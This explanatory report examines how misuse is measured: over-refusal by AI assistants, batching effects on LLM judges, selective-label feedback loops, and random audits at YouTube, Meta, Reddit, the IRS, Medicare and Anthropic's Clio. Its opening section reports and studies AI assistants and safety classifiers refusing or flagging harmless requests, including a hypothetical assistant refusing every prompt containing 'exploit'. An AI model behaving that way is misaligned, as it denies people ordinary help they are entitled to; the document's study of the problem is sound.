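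### Does training on attacks make assistants suspicious?

AI assistants sometimes refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which researchers call over-refusal. Developers use red-team attacks to teach assistants what to refuse, so assistants may learn to expect attacks.

Suppose the word "exploit" appears in 20% of attacks and 1% of ordinary requests. In a training set that is half attacks, 95% of the prompts containing the word are attacks. If only one in 1,000 real requests is an attack, 2% of the requests containing the word are attacks. An assistant that learned to refuse every request containing the word would turn away about 50 harmless requests for each attack.

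This shows how the training mix could cause over-refusal, but real assistants learn from much more than single words. To test the explanation, a developer could train copies of one model with different shares of attacks in the training data, keep everything else the same, and compare how often they refuse a random sample of harmless requests. Over-refusal alone would not confirm the explanation, because other causes would produce the same behavior.

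Automated reviewers sometimes flag too much by design, as with the original biology filter for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic deliberately made too wide. They can also flag too much because their instructions lack detail. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only the names and short descriptions of Bluesky's forbidden categories, the models flagged far more random posts than the human annotators did. Detailed rules about what each category covers and excludes roughly halved the number of flags. The models' training was the same in both cases, so many of the extra flags came from missing detail in the prompt.

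The same study compared Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, with the general model it was built from. On random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard scored 0.14 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while the general model scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap. These results don't show that safety training made the model more likely to flag harmless posts, because a low F1 can come from missed violations as well as false alarms, and Llama Guard had been trained on a different set of rules.

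The evidence that some models flag too much is clearer. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) to judge sentences one at a time. Llama 3 called 37% of the sentences in one collection toxic, when the correct share was 11%, even though the prompt had told it to answer "no" if unsure. But the researchers did not vary the models' training, so the result can't show whether attack data was responsible.

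Adding balanced examples improved OpenAI's 2022 classifier, which is still the best evidence here that unbalanced examples cause false alarms. That classifier scored text and did not decide whether to help anyone. The result makes the explanation for over-refusal more plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the over-refusal in today's assistants comes from attack data.

### The other items in the prompt

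To save money, companies often put many items into one prompt and ask a model for a verdict on each. The model then judges each item with the other items and its earlier verdicts in context, so even a model without long-term memory has something like a recent history.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured how much this matters on three tasks: judging whether social-media comments were harmful, grading short science answers, and predicting star ratings from reviews. Each task had 2,000 items, and each model judged every item alone and in several random batches of 25.

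For five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, moving an item to a new random batch changed 11 to 22% of decisions about harm and grades. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6 to 15% of their decisions. Star ratings were easier, and only 3 to 4% of those decisions changed.

Batching hardly changed the models' overall accuracy. Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive item (such as a harmful comment) above a randomly chosen negative one. For the five smaller models, the change was between −0.033 and +0.010.

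A model's accuracy can stay the same even when it gets different items wrong. Suppose it misjudges 30 of 100 comments when it sees them alone and 30 when it sees them in a batch, but misjudges only 22 of them both times. Its accuracy is 70% in both cases, yet 16 comments receive a different decision, which a company that checked only accuracy would miss.

Batching did not make all models flag more comments. Gemma 4 flagged 49% of the comments when it judged each one alone and 31% when it judged them in batches, while a small Qwen3 model went from 58% to 60%. Even with a majority vote over fifteen random batches, the verdict differed from the one given to the item alone for 8 to 18% of the harm and grading decisions.

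The main experiment randomised which items appeared together but did not vary the share of harmful ones. It therefore shows that an item's neighbours affect how it is judged, but not what effect a prompt full of violations has. In an earlier, smaller test, Xie and Alanwar surrounded 144 borderline comments with either harmless or harmful ones. The surrounding comments affected the judgments of a closed commercial model as well as those of the open models.

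#### When the share of harmful items changes

Ghorbanpour and Fraser varied the share of harmful text directly. They built prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens from unrelated sentences, made 5, 10, 25 or 50% of the text harmful, and asked the models to list the harmful sentences. As the share rose, the models predicted harm more readily and found a larger proportion of the harmful sentences.

When the models judged sentences one at a time, they greatly overestimated how many were harmful. In a long prompt, the number they flagged was closer to the truth. The researchers suggest that the long prompt gave the models a better idea of how many sentences were harmful but didn't help them enough to tell which ones. When half of the text was harmful, the models became worse at recognising the harmless sentences, so a harmless post would probably be more likely to be wrongly flagged in a prompt with many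 violations.

In a study of a different task, batching moved one model's acceptance rates towards the middle. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) had two models decide which research papers were relevant to five literature reviews. In the four reviews where 2.9% to 17.4% of papers were relevant, Llama 3.3's acceptance rate was 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points higher when it judged papers in batches of 20 than when it judged them one at a time. In the review where 53% were relevant, its acceptance rate was 25 points lower in batches.

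That resembles a rough quota, though the high-end result comes from only one review. GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate hardly changed in the three reviews with the smallest relevant shares, but it rose 6 points where 17.4% of papers were relevant and fell 11 points where 53% were. The extra acceptances at low shares are the opposite of what happened with harmful sentences, where batching reduced flags. The effect seems to depend on the task and on how the model judges items alone.

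Telling the models the true share had little effect. One sentence giving the exact figure changed none of Llama 3.3's 6,642 decisions when it judged papers in batches, and at most 2.3% when it judged them individually. The sentence changed up to 9.3% of GPT-5-mini's decisions but did not reliably improve them. By contrast, the students who looked for blast cells shifted their criterion a great deal when researchers told them the base rate. Telling a model that "only 0.1% of conversations are violations" may therefore not correct its decisions as the odds formula would.

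#### Tests on frontier models

Most of these models were small. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the leading models in early 2026. Each model judged an item either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier items, whose answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly mixed. One task was to say whether a forum comment was appropriate.

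Across all tasks and histories, a model's most common verdict changed in 15.3% of the combinations tested, compared with about 11% for forum comments. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the models sometimes gave different answers under identical conditions. The verdicts that changed most were generally on items where a model had already given inconsistent answers.

Fifty earlier items had about the same effect as five, whereas people who worry about moderators imagine the effect building slowly with experience. An evenly mixed history also shifted verdicts, so part of the effect comes from having any history at all. A team whose model behaved differently in a flagged queue therefore could not attribute all of the difference to the high share of violations.

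Some evidence points to contrast instead, where bad examples make the next item look better. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) asked older models, including GPT-4, to score how relevant documents were to a search. The models tended to give documents lower scores after highly relevant ones. If harmfulness worked the same way, a mildly abusive post would get a lower harm score after a run of threats, much as the dot experiments suggest for human moderators.

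*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most AI judges kept most of their safety verdicts when researchers added information to the prompt, even when it was new and relevant. They were more likely to change their verdicts on samples containing rarer words. This stability gives some protection against being misled by surrounding samples, but a judge that ignores those samples may also ignore context that shows a request is innocent.

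So the other items in a prompt can change an automated reviewer's verdict, but the studies disagree on whether a run of violations makes it harsher. A company can prevent earlier posts from influencing the verdict by giving each post its own prompt, but it can't reset a human moderator between posts.

### Learning from a record of its own flags

The effect of past cases can last much longer if developers retrain a model on decisions about the posts it flagged. A reviewer labels those posts as violations or harmless, but the rest receive no label, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty, which is that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions of the system it is meant to improve.

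Bail is the usual example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a court can find out whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not whether a detained one would have. A model trained on these records learns only about people judges chose to release.

Researchers often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of case. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail here, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. For example, if a filter never flagged scams written in a certain dialect, there would be no labelled examples of them to give more weight to.

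De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using consistent expert decisions to fill some of the gaps. In moderation, this might mean treating a type of post as harmless if experienced moderators always leave it up. This approach would work only if the moderators were right, since the model would also learn any mistake they shared.

#### How a small difference can run away

Suppose a service has equal numbers of comments and marketplace listings. Reviewers check 1,000 posts a week, chosen at random within each type, and find that 11% of the comments and 10% of the listings are violations. In the first week they check 500 of each. After that, the service divides each week's checks between the two types in proportion to the violations found in each the week before.

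The first week turns up 55 violations in comments and 50 in listings, so comments get 52.4% of the next week's checks. That is exactly their share of all violations. But reviewers are now checking more comments, so they find more violations there, and the service moves still more checks to comments. On average, each week multiplies the ratio of comment checks to listing checks by 1.1:

| Week | Checks on comments | Violations found in comments | Violations found in listings |
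|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 524 | 58 | 48 |
| 11 | 722 | 79 | 28 |
| 26 | 915 | 101 | 8 |
| 53 | 993 | 109 | 1 |

After a year, nearly all recorded violations are in comments, although listings break the rules almost as often. The service checks only seven listings that week, so there is a 48% chance that none is a violation, in which case it would stop checking listings altogether.

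This is a simple version of the process that *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed for software that decides where to send police. In the paper's model, an urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, the colour of the ball drawn decides which area an officer visits. The ball goes back, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too.

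If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits to each settles at a value that depends on the urn's starting balls and early luck, so the split can stay uneven. Ensign and colleagues proved that if the rates are 10% and 11%, the share of visits to the second area eventually approaches 100%.

But "eventually" can be a very long time. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, a rough calculation that ignores luck gives the second area only about 61% of visits after 2,600 recorded crimes. The moderation example moves faster because it uses only the latest week's results, while the urn keeps every recorded crime. How quickly a real system would drift therefore depends a good deal on how much old data its developers keep.

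Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations that used police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California, and gradually discarded old records. When the system learned only from crimes that officers found, it eventually sent virtually all patrols to the area with the most recorded crime. The estimated rates would have justified sending 57 to 61% of patrols there, depending on which other area it was compared with.

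Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it, even under the generous assumption that residents report crimes in proportion to how often they happen. User reports might help a moderation system in the same way, since people can report posts that the classifier missed. They would help less if some communities rarely report anything.

The proposed repair corrects for where officers looked. If 90% of visits went to one area, the system discards 90% of the crimes found there and only 10% of those found in the other. In the moderation example, a simpler version would divide the number of violations found by the number of checks. Even in week 26, this gives about 11% for comments and 10% for listings. The repair requires some checks to continue everywhere, and it becomes unreliable when there are only a few.

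#### Whether the model ends up too suspicious

A runaway feedback loop changes which posts a system checks. Its effect on the overall estimate of misuse depends on how developers treat the unchecked posts.

A model trained only on reviewed cases learns the queue's base rate, which was 59% in the two-filter example, compared with 0.1% across all conversations. Counting every unreviewed conversation as harmless causes the opposite error. The reviewer confirmed 720 of the 1,000 violations, so the other 280 would be labelled harmless and the training data would imply a base rate of 0.072%. The model would also learn to repeat the filters' misses.

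Bluesky shows how large that second error could be. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) estimates that the service labels only 22% of harmful posts, and Majumdar and colleagues estimate 12%. Both teams labelled only 1,000 random posts, so neither estimate is precise.

Majumdar and colleagues also checked 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones and judged 35% of them harmful. A developer who treated all of these as harmless would train a new model on wrong labels for about 350 of the posts nearest the boundary between harmful and harmless.

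OpenAI's early classifier had a partial safeguard against both errors. Markov and colleagues always sent some random prompts for labelling along with those the classifier picked out as suspicious or uncertain, so part of the training data still reflected ordinary use.

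## Where flagged and random samples both exist, how far apart are they?

In Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky study, the same people judged already labelled posts and random posts under the same policy, and harmful posts were about 31 times as common among the labelled ones. Larger organisations have run random checks for years, but they usually count flagged and random samples in different units. For the random checks, YouTube and Meta sample views, the US tax authority samples tax returns, and Medicare samples medical bills.

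### Random views on YouTube

YouTube's violative view rate is the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. A view counts no matter how briefly the person watched. Staff sample views rather than videos, so a video with a million views is a thousand times as likely to be sampled as one with a thousand. Trained reviewers judge the sampled videos. The rate excludes spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

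Google paid a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to assess the method. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) explains that YouTube sorts views into groups by a classifier's risk score and draws several thousand a day at random from within the groups. YouTube oversamples the riskier groups, then weights the results so that this doesn't inflate the overall rate.

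Barnett considered the method sound, but he did not have YouTube's underlying data or assess how well the reviewers judged the videos. If the reviewers consistently misread a rule, a larger sample would not correct the error.

A single day's sample is noisy. In Barnett's invented example, 4,000 views from a service with a true rate of 0.2% give an estimate that could plausibly fall between 0.1% and 0.3%. Most of that noise averages out over 91 days. For the first quarter of 2021, YouTube put the rate at 0.18%, give or take 0.01 percentage points.

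YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reported that the rate had fallen by more than 70% between late 2017 and late 2020. By early 2023 it had roughly halved again, to 0.08 to 0.10%.

In the first quarter of 2021, YouTube removed 9.6 million individual videos and another 59 million by closing the channels that held them. It removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*. The Indian news agency IANS put the worldwide total for April to June 2026 at about 11 million in *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026).

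Both sets of figures can be right, partly because many removed videos had almost no audience. In 2021 YouTube said that 75% of the videos it removed were taken down before they reached ten views. A reviewer who judges such videos all day handles material that hardly any user has seen.

YouTube also announced that automated flagging could detect 94% of all violating content. That figure is probably the share of removed videos that automated flagging found first, since YouTube's enforcement reports break removals down by how each video was first found. If so, it doesn't measure the share of all violations that YouTube catches, because it leaves out the videos YouTube never found.

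### What a rise in removals can mean

YouTube removed 3.44 million videos uploaded from India in April to June 2026, 28% more than in the previous quarter. We can't tell from the count alone whether people in India broke the rules more often or uploaded more videos, or whether YouTube's classifiers improved.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, make the same point about hate speech: more removals can mean more hate speech, more moderation or a change of policy. In this invented example, removals rise by half in every case:

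| What changed | Violations | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting quarter | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| People broke the rules more often | 1,500 | 750 | 750 |
| The classifier improved | 1,000 | 750 | 250 |
| The classifier improved and violations fell | 800 | 750 | 50 |
| A new rule covered 500 more posts | 1,500 | 750 | 750 |

Reviewers could use a random sample of content that is still up to tell an increase in rule-breaking from better detection. To tell it from a rule change, they would also have to judge the sample under the old rule. For example, YouTube tightened its gambling policy in early 2025, which slightly raised the violative view rate, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

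Mistakes also push the count up without any change in users' behaviour. Meta disclosed in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled the number of wrong removals for a very brief period in late 2025. Google once raised its count of removed comments for a single quarter from 843 million to 894 million because of a fault in its reporting system.

A fall in removals is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that a platform is leaving up more harmful content, making fewer mistakes, or both. After Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, it took less action on hateful content and dangerous organisations. Social Media Today concluded that less enforcement meant more harm. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta emphasised that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%.

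With a prevalence figure, researchers can also calculate recall. Wei and colleagues get the total number of violations by multiplying the number of posts by the share that break the rules. This requires prevalence per post, but YouTube and Meta publish prevalence per view, so outsiders can't simply combine it with the removal counts.

### Meta's samples, and the people who label them

Meta draws a sample of content that people saw on Facebook or Instagram, and reviewers label what should not have been there. It publishes a separate figure for each policy area, so there is no single rate to set beside YouTube's. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) highlights these changes:

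| Share of views | October–December 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

About 0.2% of Facebook views, or one in 500, are of forbidden violent content. Among the posts Meta removes, about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram are violations. The view and removal figures have different units and cover different rules, so their ratio would not meaningfully measure the gap between the samples. Still, anyone who learned about Facebook from its removed posts would have a very inaccurate idea of what its users normally see.

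Removals can also be a small share of content and still be very numerous. People produced hundreds of billions of items on the two services in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta removed less than 1% of them, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). That could still be more than a billion removals.

Changes in labelling can shift a measurement even when the sample is random. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the measured share of Instagram views with nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, an increase of about half. Meta attributed this to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked. If the newer labels are more accurate, the earlier figure was about a third too low.

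The 2026 fall in nudity on Facebook needs the same caution. Meta credits language models that helped it find violations it had been missing. But in March it had also announced that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence. If that change affected these figures, some of the apparent fall may have come from the new measurement method. By contrast, Meta attributes the rise in violent content to world events, which presumably gave people more violent footage to share.

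### What Reddit's moderators left up

Volunteer moderators on Reddit removed only a small part of the comments that broke widely shared rules, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022). The study covered 97 of the most popular communities and counted a comment as a violation if it broke any of eight norms that most large communities enforce, such as those against bigotry, personal attacks and pornographic links.

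The researchers drew 5,000 random comments from each community, all posted between May 2016 and March 2017 and still online. They drew up to 2,000 more per community from the last three weeks of December 2020. There were far too many comments to read, so they trained 97 classifiers, each on one community's past removals, and flagged any comment that at least 80 of the classifiers picked out.

Trained annotators then judged a random selection of the flagged comments, with three people reading each one. They did not know that software had flagged the comments. About one flagged comment in five was a violation. To see what the classifiers had missed, one of the researchers also read a sample of unflagged comments and found that about 1% were violations.

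In the community r/videos, the classifiers flagged about 25% of comments, and about 20% of those were violations, which makes 5% of all comments. At a violation rate of 1%, the unflagged 75% add another 0.75%, for a total of 5.75%, close to the published estimate of 5.95%. Despite the low rate, unflagged comments contain about 13% of the violations in this example because there are so many of them.

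That 1% is also uncertain. For the earlier period, it is based on about four violations among 400 unflagged comments, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 2.5%.

Across all 97 communities, Park and colleagues estimated that 6.25% of the comments still online in 2016–17 were violations (95% confidence interval 5.36 to 7.13%). For December 2020, they estimated 4.28% (2.50 to 6.26%). Moderators had removed 4.86% of all violations in the first period and 10.54% in the second.

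#### Too many and too few at once

Moderators removed about 2.8 million comments in the first period, but the published rates imply that only around 800,000 broke one of the eight norms. Most of the others presumably broke a community's own rules, like r/science's ban on comments that aren't about the science. About 16 million violations of the eight norms stayed up.

Someone who treated the removed comments as typical of Reddit would therefore think that nearly three in ten comments were violations, more than four times the real share. Counting only the violations among the removed comments would also miss about 19 of every 20 violations on the site.

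The removals also gave a distorted picture of which violations were common. In 2016–17, moderators caught about 35% of comments with pornographic links, which are easy for an automated rule to recognise, but only 4% of inflammatory political comments. Nearly half of the violations that stayed up were personal attacks, and fewer than 1% were pornographic links.

Violations made up 0.9% of the comments left up in r/AskHistorians but 14.5% in r/politics, so a volunteer who moderates just one of them could know it well and still be badly wrong about Reddit as a whole. Excluding the political and adult communities lowered the overall rate only to 5.26%.

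The 6.25% figure depends heavily on the definition of a violation. Kumar and colleagues used a much stricter test and found that only 0.8% of Reddit comments were toxic. Some communities allow things that the eight norms forbid, which would make Park and colleagues' rate too high. But the annotators also ignored local rules and read each comment without the conversation around it, and both would make the rate too low. The rate is also a share of comments, not views. Other users scored violations lower than the average comment, so violations may have been less prominent on the page.

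Companies, like volunteer moderators, can have low removal rates. Park and colleagues cite internal Facebook documents, made public by a whistleblower, according to which the company acted on 3 to 5% of hate speech. YouTube's 94% is far higher, but much of the difference probably comes from the two percentages having different denominators.

### The people behind the reports

Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the last quarter of 2025, up from over 2 million in the quarter before. Each report concerns an item or an incident, and one person can account for many reports, so these totals don't show that there were millions of offenders who each meant to abuse a child or enjoy the abuse.

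In February 2021 Facebook published an analysis of 150 accounts it had reported for uploading child abuse material in July and August 2020 and January 2021. The company estimated that more than 75% showed no intent to harm a child. Many people appeared to have shared the material for other reasons, such as outrage or a bad joke.

Repeated sharing also inflated the number of reports. Copies of six videos accounted for more than half of the child exploitation content Facebook reported in October and November 2020.

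This is the best available example of how violation differs from misuse. All of the accounts had uploaded forbidden material, and sharing it can harm the child again whatever the sharer intended. But if Facebook's staff judged these people correctly, an investigator who inferred a sexual interest in children from the upload alone would have been wrong about most of them.

Facebook may have misjudged intent, because it had to infer it from what people did on the service, and someone with a sexual interest in children has good reason to appear outraged or amused. Facebook also had an interest in a reassuring answer, and it warned against treating the result as a precise measure. Even if the 150 accounts were a random sample of those reported, a result of 75% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

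The accounts were also a selected group. Matching software is good at finding copies of known files, including videos that spread widely because they shock people. It is much worse at finding new material, and the people who produce it may be the most dangerous. So the 75% can't be applied to everyone who shares abuse material.

It also doesn't fit all of the reports that Meta sends now. More than 660,000 of its reports from late 2025 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as adults asking minors for sexual images. Innocent explanations are presumably much rarer in these cases than among people who forwarded a shocking video.

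### Random audits of tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has both flagged and random samples of the same population. Most of its audits are of returns that show signs of an error, such as income that doesn't match an employer's records or a high score from a formula. Its National Research Program also audits returns chosen at random within groups, including many that nobody had reason to suspect. The results help the IRS estimate how much tax people fail to report and update the formula that selects other returns.

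Targeted audits find errors more often than random audits of the same kind of return would, because they select returns that are likely to contain errors. But their published success rates can't be compared directly with the random results. Many targeted audits are done by post and check a single item, and a taxpayer who never replies can lose a credit that may have been legitimate. Random audits generally cover more of the return, so they can find small mistakes in items that a targeted audit wouldn't check.

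Random samples can also show that a problem is common. Using the random audits of 2001 tax returns, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, reported that 61% of sole proprietors had underreported their business income. An auditor who thought most sole proprietors did this would have been right, although a small minority accounted for most of the money involved.

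The IRS uses the random audits in its official estimate of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. For 2022 it projected a gap of $696 billion, of which $539 billion came from underreporting on filed returns. Random audits supply much of the evidence for individual income tax, while other parts of the estimate rely on other data. Because audits take years, the IRS based the 2022 projection on how people complied from 2014 to 2016.

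Auditors miss things even when they check a return thoroughly, so the IRS compares examiners who handled similar returns. If some regularly find much more unreported income than others, the others have probably missed some, and a statistical model adds an estimate of the missing amount. The same comparison could work for content reviewers, but it can't reveal anything that all the reviewers miss.

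Random audits often miss sophisticated tax evasion. In a 2021 working paper, John Guyton, Daniel Reck, Gabriel Zucman and colleagues combined random audits with data from targeted enforcement. They found that the random audits missed most evasion through offshore accounts and through pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxed on their owners' returns. After correcting for this, they estimated that the top 1% of earners failed to report more than 20% of their true income. About 6 percentage points of that came from sophisticated evasion that the random audits had missed.

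Here the targeted sample corrected the random one. The random audits included rich people in known proportions, but the auditors could not see what those people had hidden. A reviewer reading random conversations would have the same difficulty with a user who writes in code or spreads a harmful project over several accounts.

### Random checks of medical bills

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, also checks a random sample of the bills it has paid. Reviewers ask the doctor or hospital for the patient's records and decide whether the payment followed the rules. For the 2024 fiscal year, they estimated that improper payments made up 7.66% of spending in Medicare's traditional programme, or $31.7 billion.

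That percentage measures improper payments, which include more than fraud. If a clinic treated a patient properly but its records don't show enough to justify the bill, the whole payment can count as improper. An investigator who works only on suspected fraud would see far more deliberate cheating than this sample contains, and might take the $31.7 billion as proof that cheating is widespread. The check can also miss fraud, because a clinic that invents a visit and forges complete records may pass.

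## How common is misuse of AI assistants?

No AI company appears to have published the share of users who misuse its assistant, or of conversations that involve misuse. The available percentages measure related things. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives a percentage of revenue, and the OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026) covers versions of ChatGPT that people customise for a particular purpose and share.

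| Source | Finding | Share of what | Sample | Who applied the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a given week | ChatGPT traffic, 2025 | OpenAI's detection system |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% triggered a filter for weapons information | Exchanges | A month of Claude traffic, December 2025 | A two-stage filter |
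| EconoTimes | 5 to 7% came from customers who broke the rules | Revenue | Anthropic's customers, January to September 2026 | Anthropic |
| OECD | 58.7% broke OpenAI's policies | Customised assistants | Assistants that researchers examined | A team led by a university in Madrid |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest, mostly because they count different things.

### Signs of distress in ChatGPT

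OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 cover people in crisis, who aren't misusing ChatGPT, so they don't directly measure misuse. They are useful here because the company explains why such rare events are hard to measure. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, in addition to the users with signs of suicidal planning. Some people belong to more than one group, so the total could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%.

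OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false alarms because a system with a stricter threshold for flagging would miss too many of the conversations it is meant to find.

False alarms can also inflate the estimated rate. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million messages actually show signs of psychosis or mania, which matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.01%. A detector with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% would flag 800 of them and about 1,000 others, for a measured share of 0.018%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, still very low by most standards, the measured share would be 0.108%, about 11 times the true share. Analysts can correct for this if they know the detector's error rates, but OpenAI did not publish them. It warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions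 and methods improved.

Small differences in definition matter too. The 0.15% of users had shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while OpenAI's figure for messages, 0.05%, also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The two figures therefore can't be combined to work out how many such messages a typical user in crisis sends.

### Percentages that do concern misuse

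The weapons filter's figure in the table is the closest to a rate of misuse, though it covers only one subject. If the filter caught 80% of real attempts, those attempts made up at most about 0.06% of exchanges. They could have been far rarer, because some of the flags were presumably mistakes.

The revenue figure covers customers whom Anthropic identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) traces it to the company's S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public. Customers who pay more count for more in this figure, so if rule-breakers paid 20 times as much as other customers on average, 6% of revenue would come from only about 0.3% of customers. But someone who runs a scam from a free account adds nothing to the revenue figure, and neither figure includes offenders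 whom Anthropic missed.

The 58.7% is a share of products, so an assistant that nobody opens counts as much as one with a million users. An assistant that would help with academic fraud may also never have been asked to. The finding is a good reason to check what people publish in OpenAI's store of customised assistants, but it doesn't show that most people who use them are cheating.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to carry them out. This ratio doesn't show how common either use is, since it would be the same if 40 conversations in a million helped scammers and 120 helped people check a suspicious message, or if the numbers were 4,000 and 12,000.

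The ratio is still useful to a reviewer. People who want to check whether a message is a scam often paste it into the chat, so a filter that looks for the wording of scams could easily flag them. If the filter couldn't tell them from scammers, and the ratio really was three to one, three quarters of its flags would fall on people trying to protect themselves.

### Random samples with Clio

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool for studying ordinary conversations without having staff read them. A model summarised each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then grouped similar summaries, and a model gave each group a title and description. In a random sample of a million conversations with Claude, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. Writing, research and education were also common.

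Anthropic used Clio to check its safety classifiers. The model rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each group of similar conversations, the researchers compared the average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation between the two was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

In the groups where the two measures disagreed, the researchers found the errors described earlier, such as flagged résumés and missed translations of explicit text. The classifiers had also wrongly flagged programming questions about security or networking, and conversations about choosing a profile picture.

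A correlation across groups can't show whether the classifiers flagged the right number of conversations, or how often the two methods agreed about individual conversations. For example, if the true shares of violations in three groups are 0.2%, 0.4% and 1%, and a classifier flags 2%, 4% and 10%, the correlation is perfect, but the classifier makes violations look ten times as common as they are. Anthropic also treated the model's scores as correct for this comparison, so any mistake the model and the classifiers shared would have made both look more accurate.

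Clio helped staff find out what kind of misuse was happening. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic worried about disinformation campaigns and people impersonating officials. It had Claude pick out conversations about American politics, grouped them with Clio and investigated the suspicious groups. Most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which broke Anthropic's rules but was much milder than what the company had feared.

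A method based on groups is bad at finding rare events. Clio's developers say that it isn't useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove that some behaviour is absent. For general research, it also drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, to protect privacy. (Anthropic lifts that restriction for safety investigations, whose results a small number of authorised staff can link to accounts.)

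### Opening the samples to outsiders

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations that took place in April and May 2026. The results for teams from Stanford and Oxford came from conversations with Claude, and those for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, came from conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

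None of the three groups set out to measure misuse. Stanford's team studied how people work with AI and found that over half of the conversations involved handing over consequential tasks (work that affects other people or is hard to undo). Oxford's team studied how people feel while using Claude, and METR studied how much time programmers save.

A sample this large could measure fairly rare misuse. If 0.1% of conversations were misuse, 250,000 of them would contain about 250 cases, and chance alone would usually keep the estimate between 0.09% and 0.11%. Labelling mistakes could distort the estimate much more. A model that found 80% of those cases and wrongly labelled 0.5% of the harmless conversations as misuse would flag about 1,450 conversations, nearly six times the true number of cases.

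Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that the tool leans towards finding harm and that its descriptions of groups sometimes "assume the worst". The instructions to the model slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps staff notice real problems. The model also tends to name an issue when asked about harm, even if the issue is tiny. A correct answer without hedging might end up in a group called "overconfidence", and ordinary legal guidance might end up in one called "uncredentialed legal advice".

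The wording of a question can also make problems look more common than they are. If researchers ask a model what went wrong in each conversation and don't let it answer "nothing", it will find a fault in all of them, and Claude's conversations will look full of problems even if the sample is random. Anthropic recommends giving the model a "nothing notable" option. It also recommends estimating how common something is with fixed categories rather than open-ended groups, which can differ between two runs on the same data.

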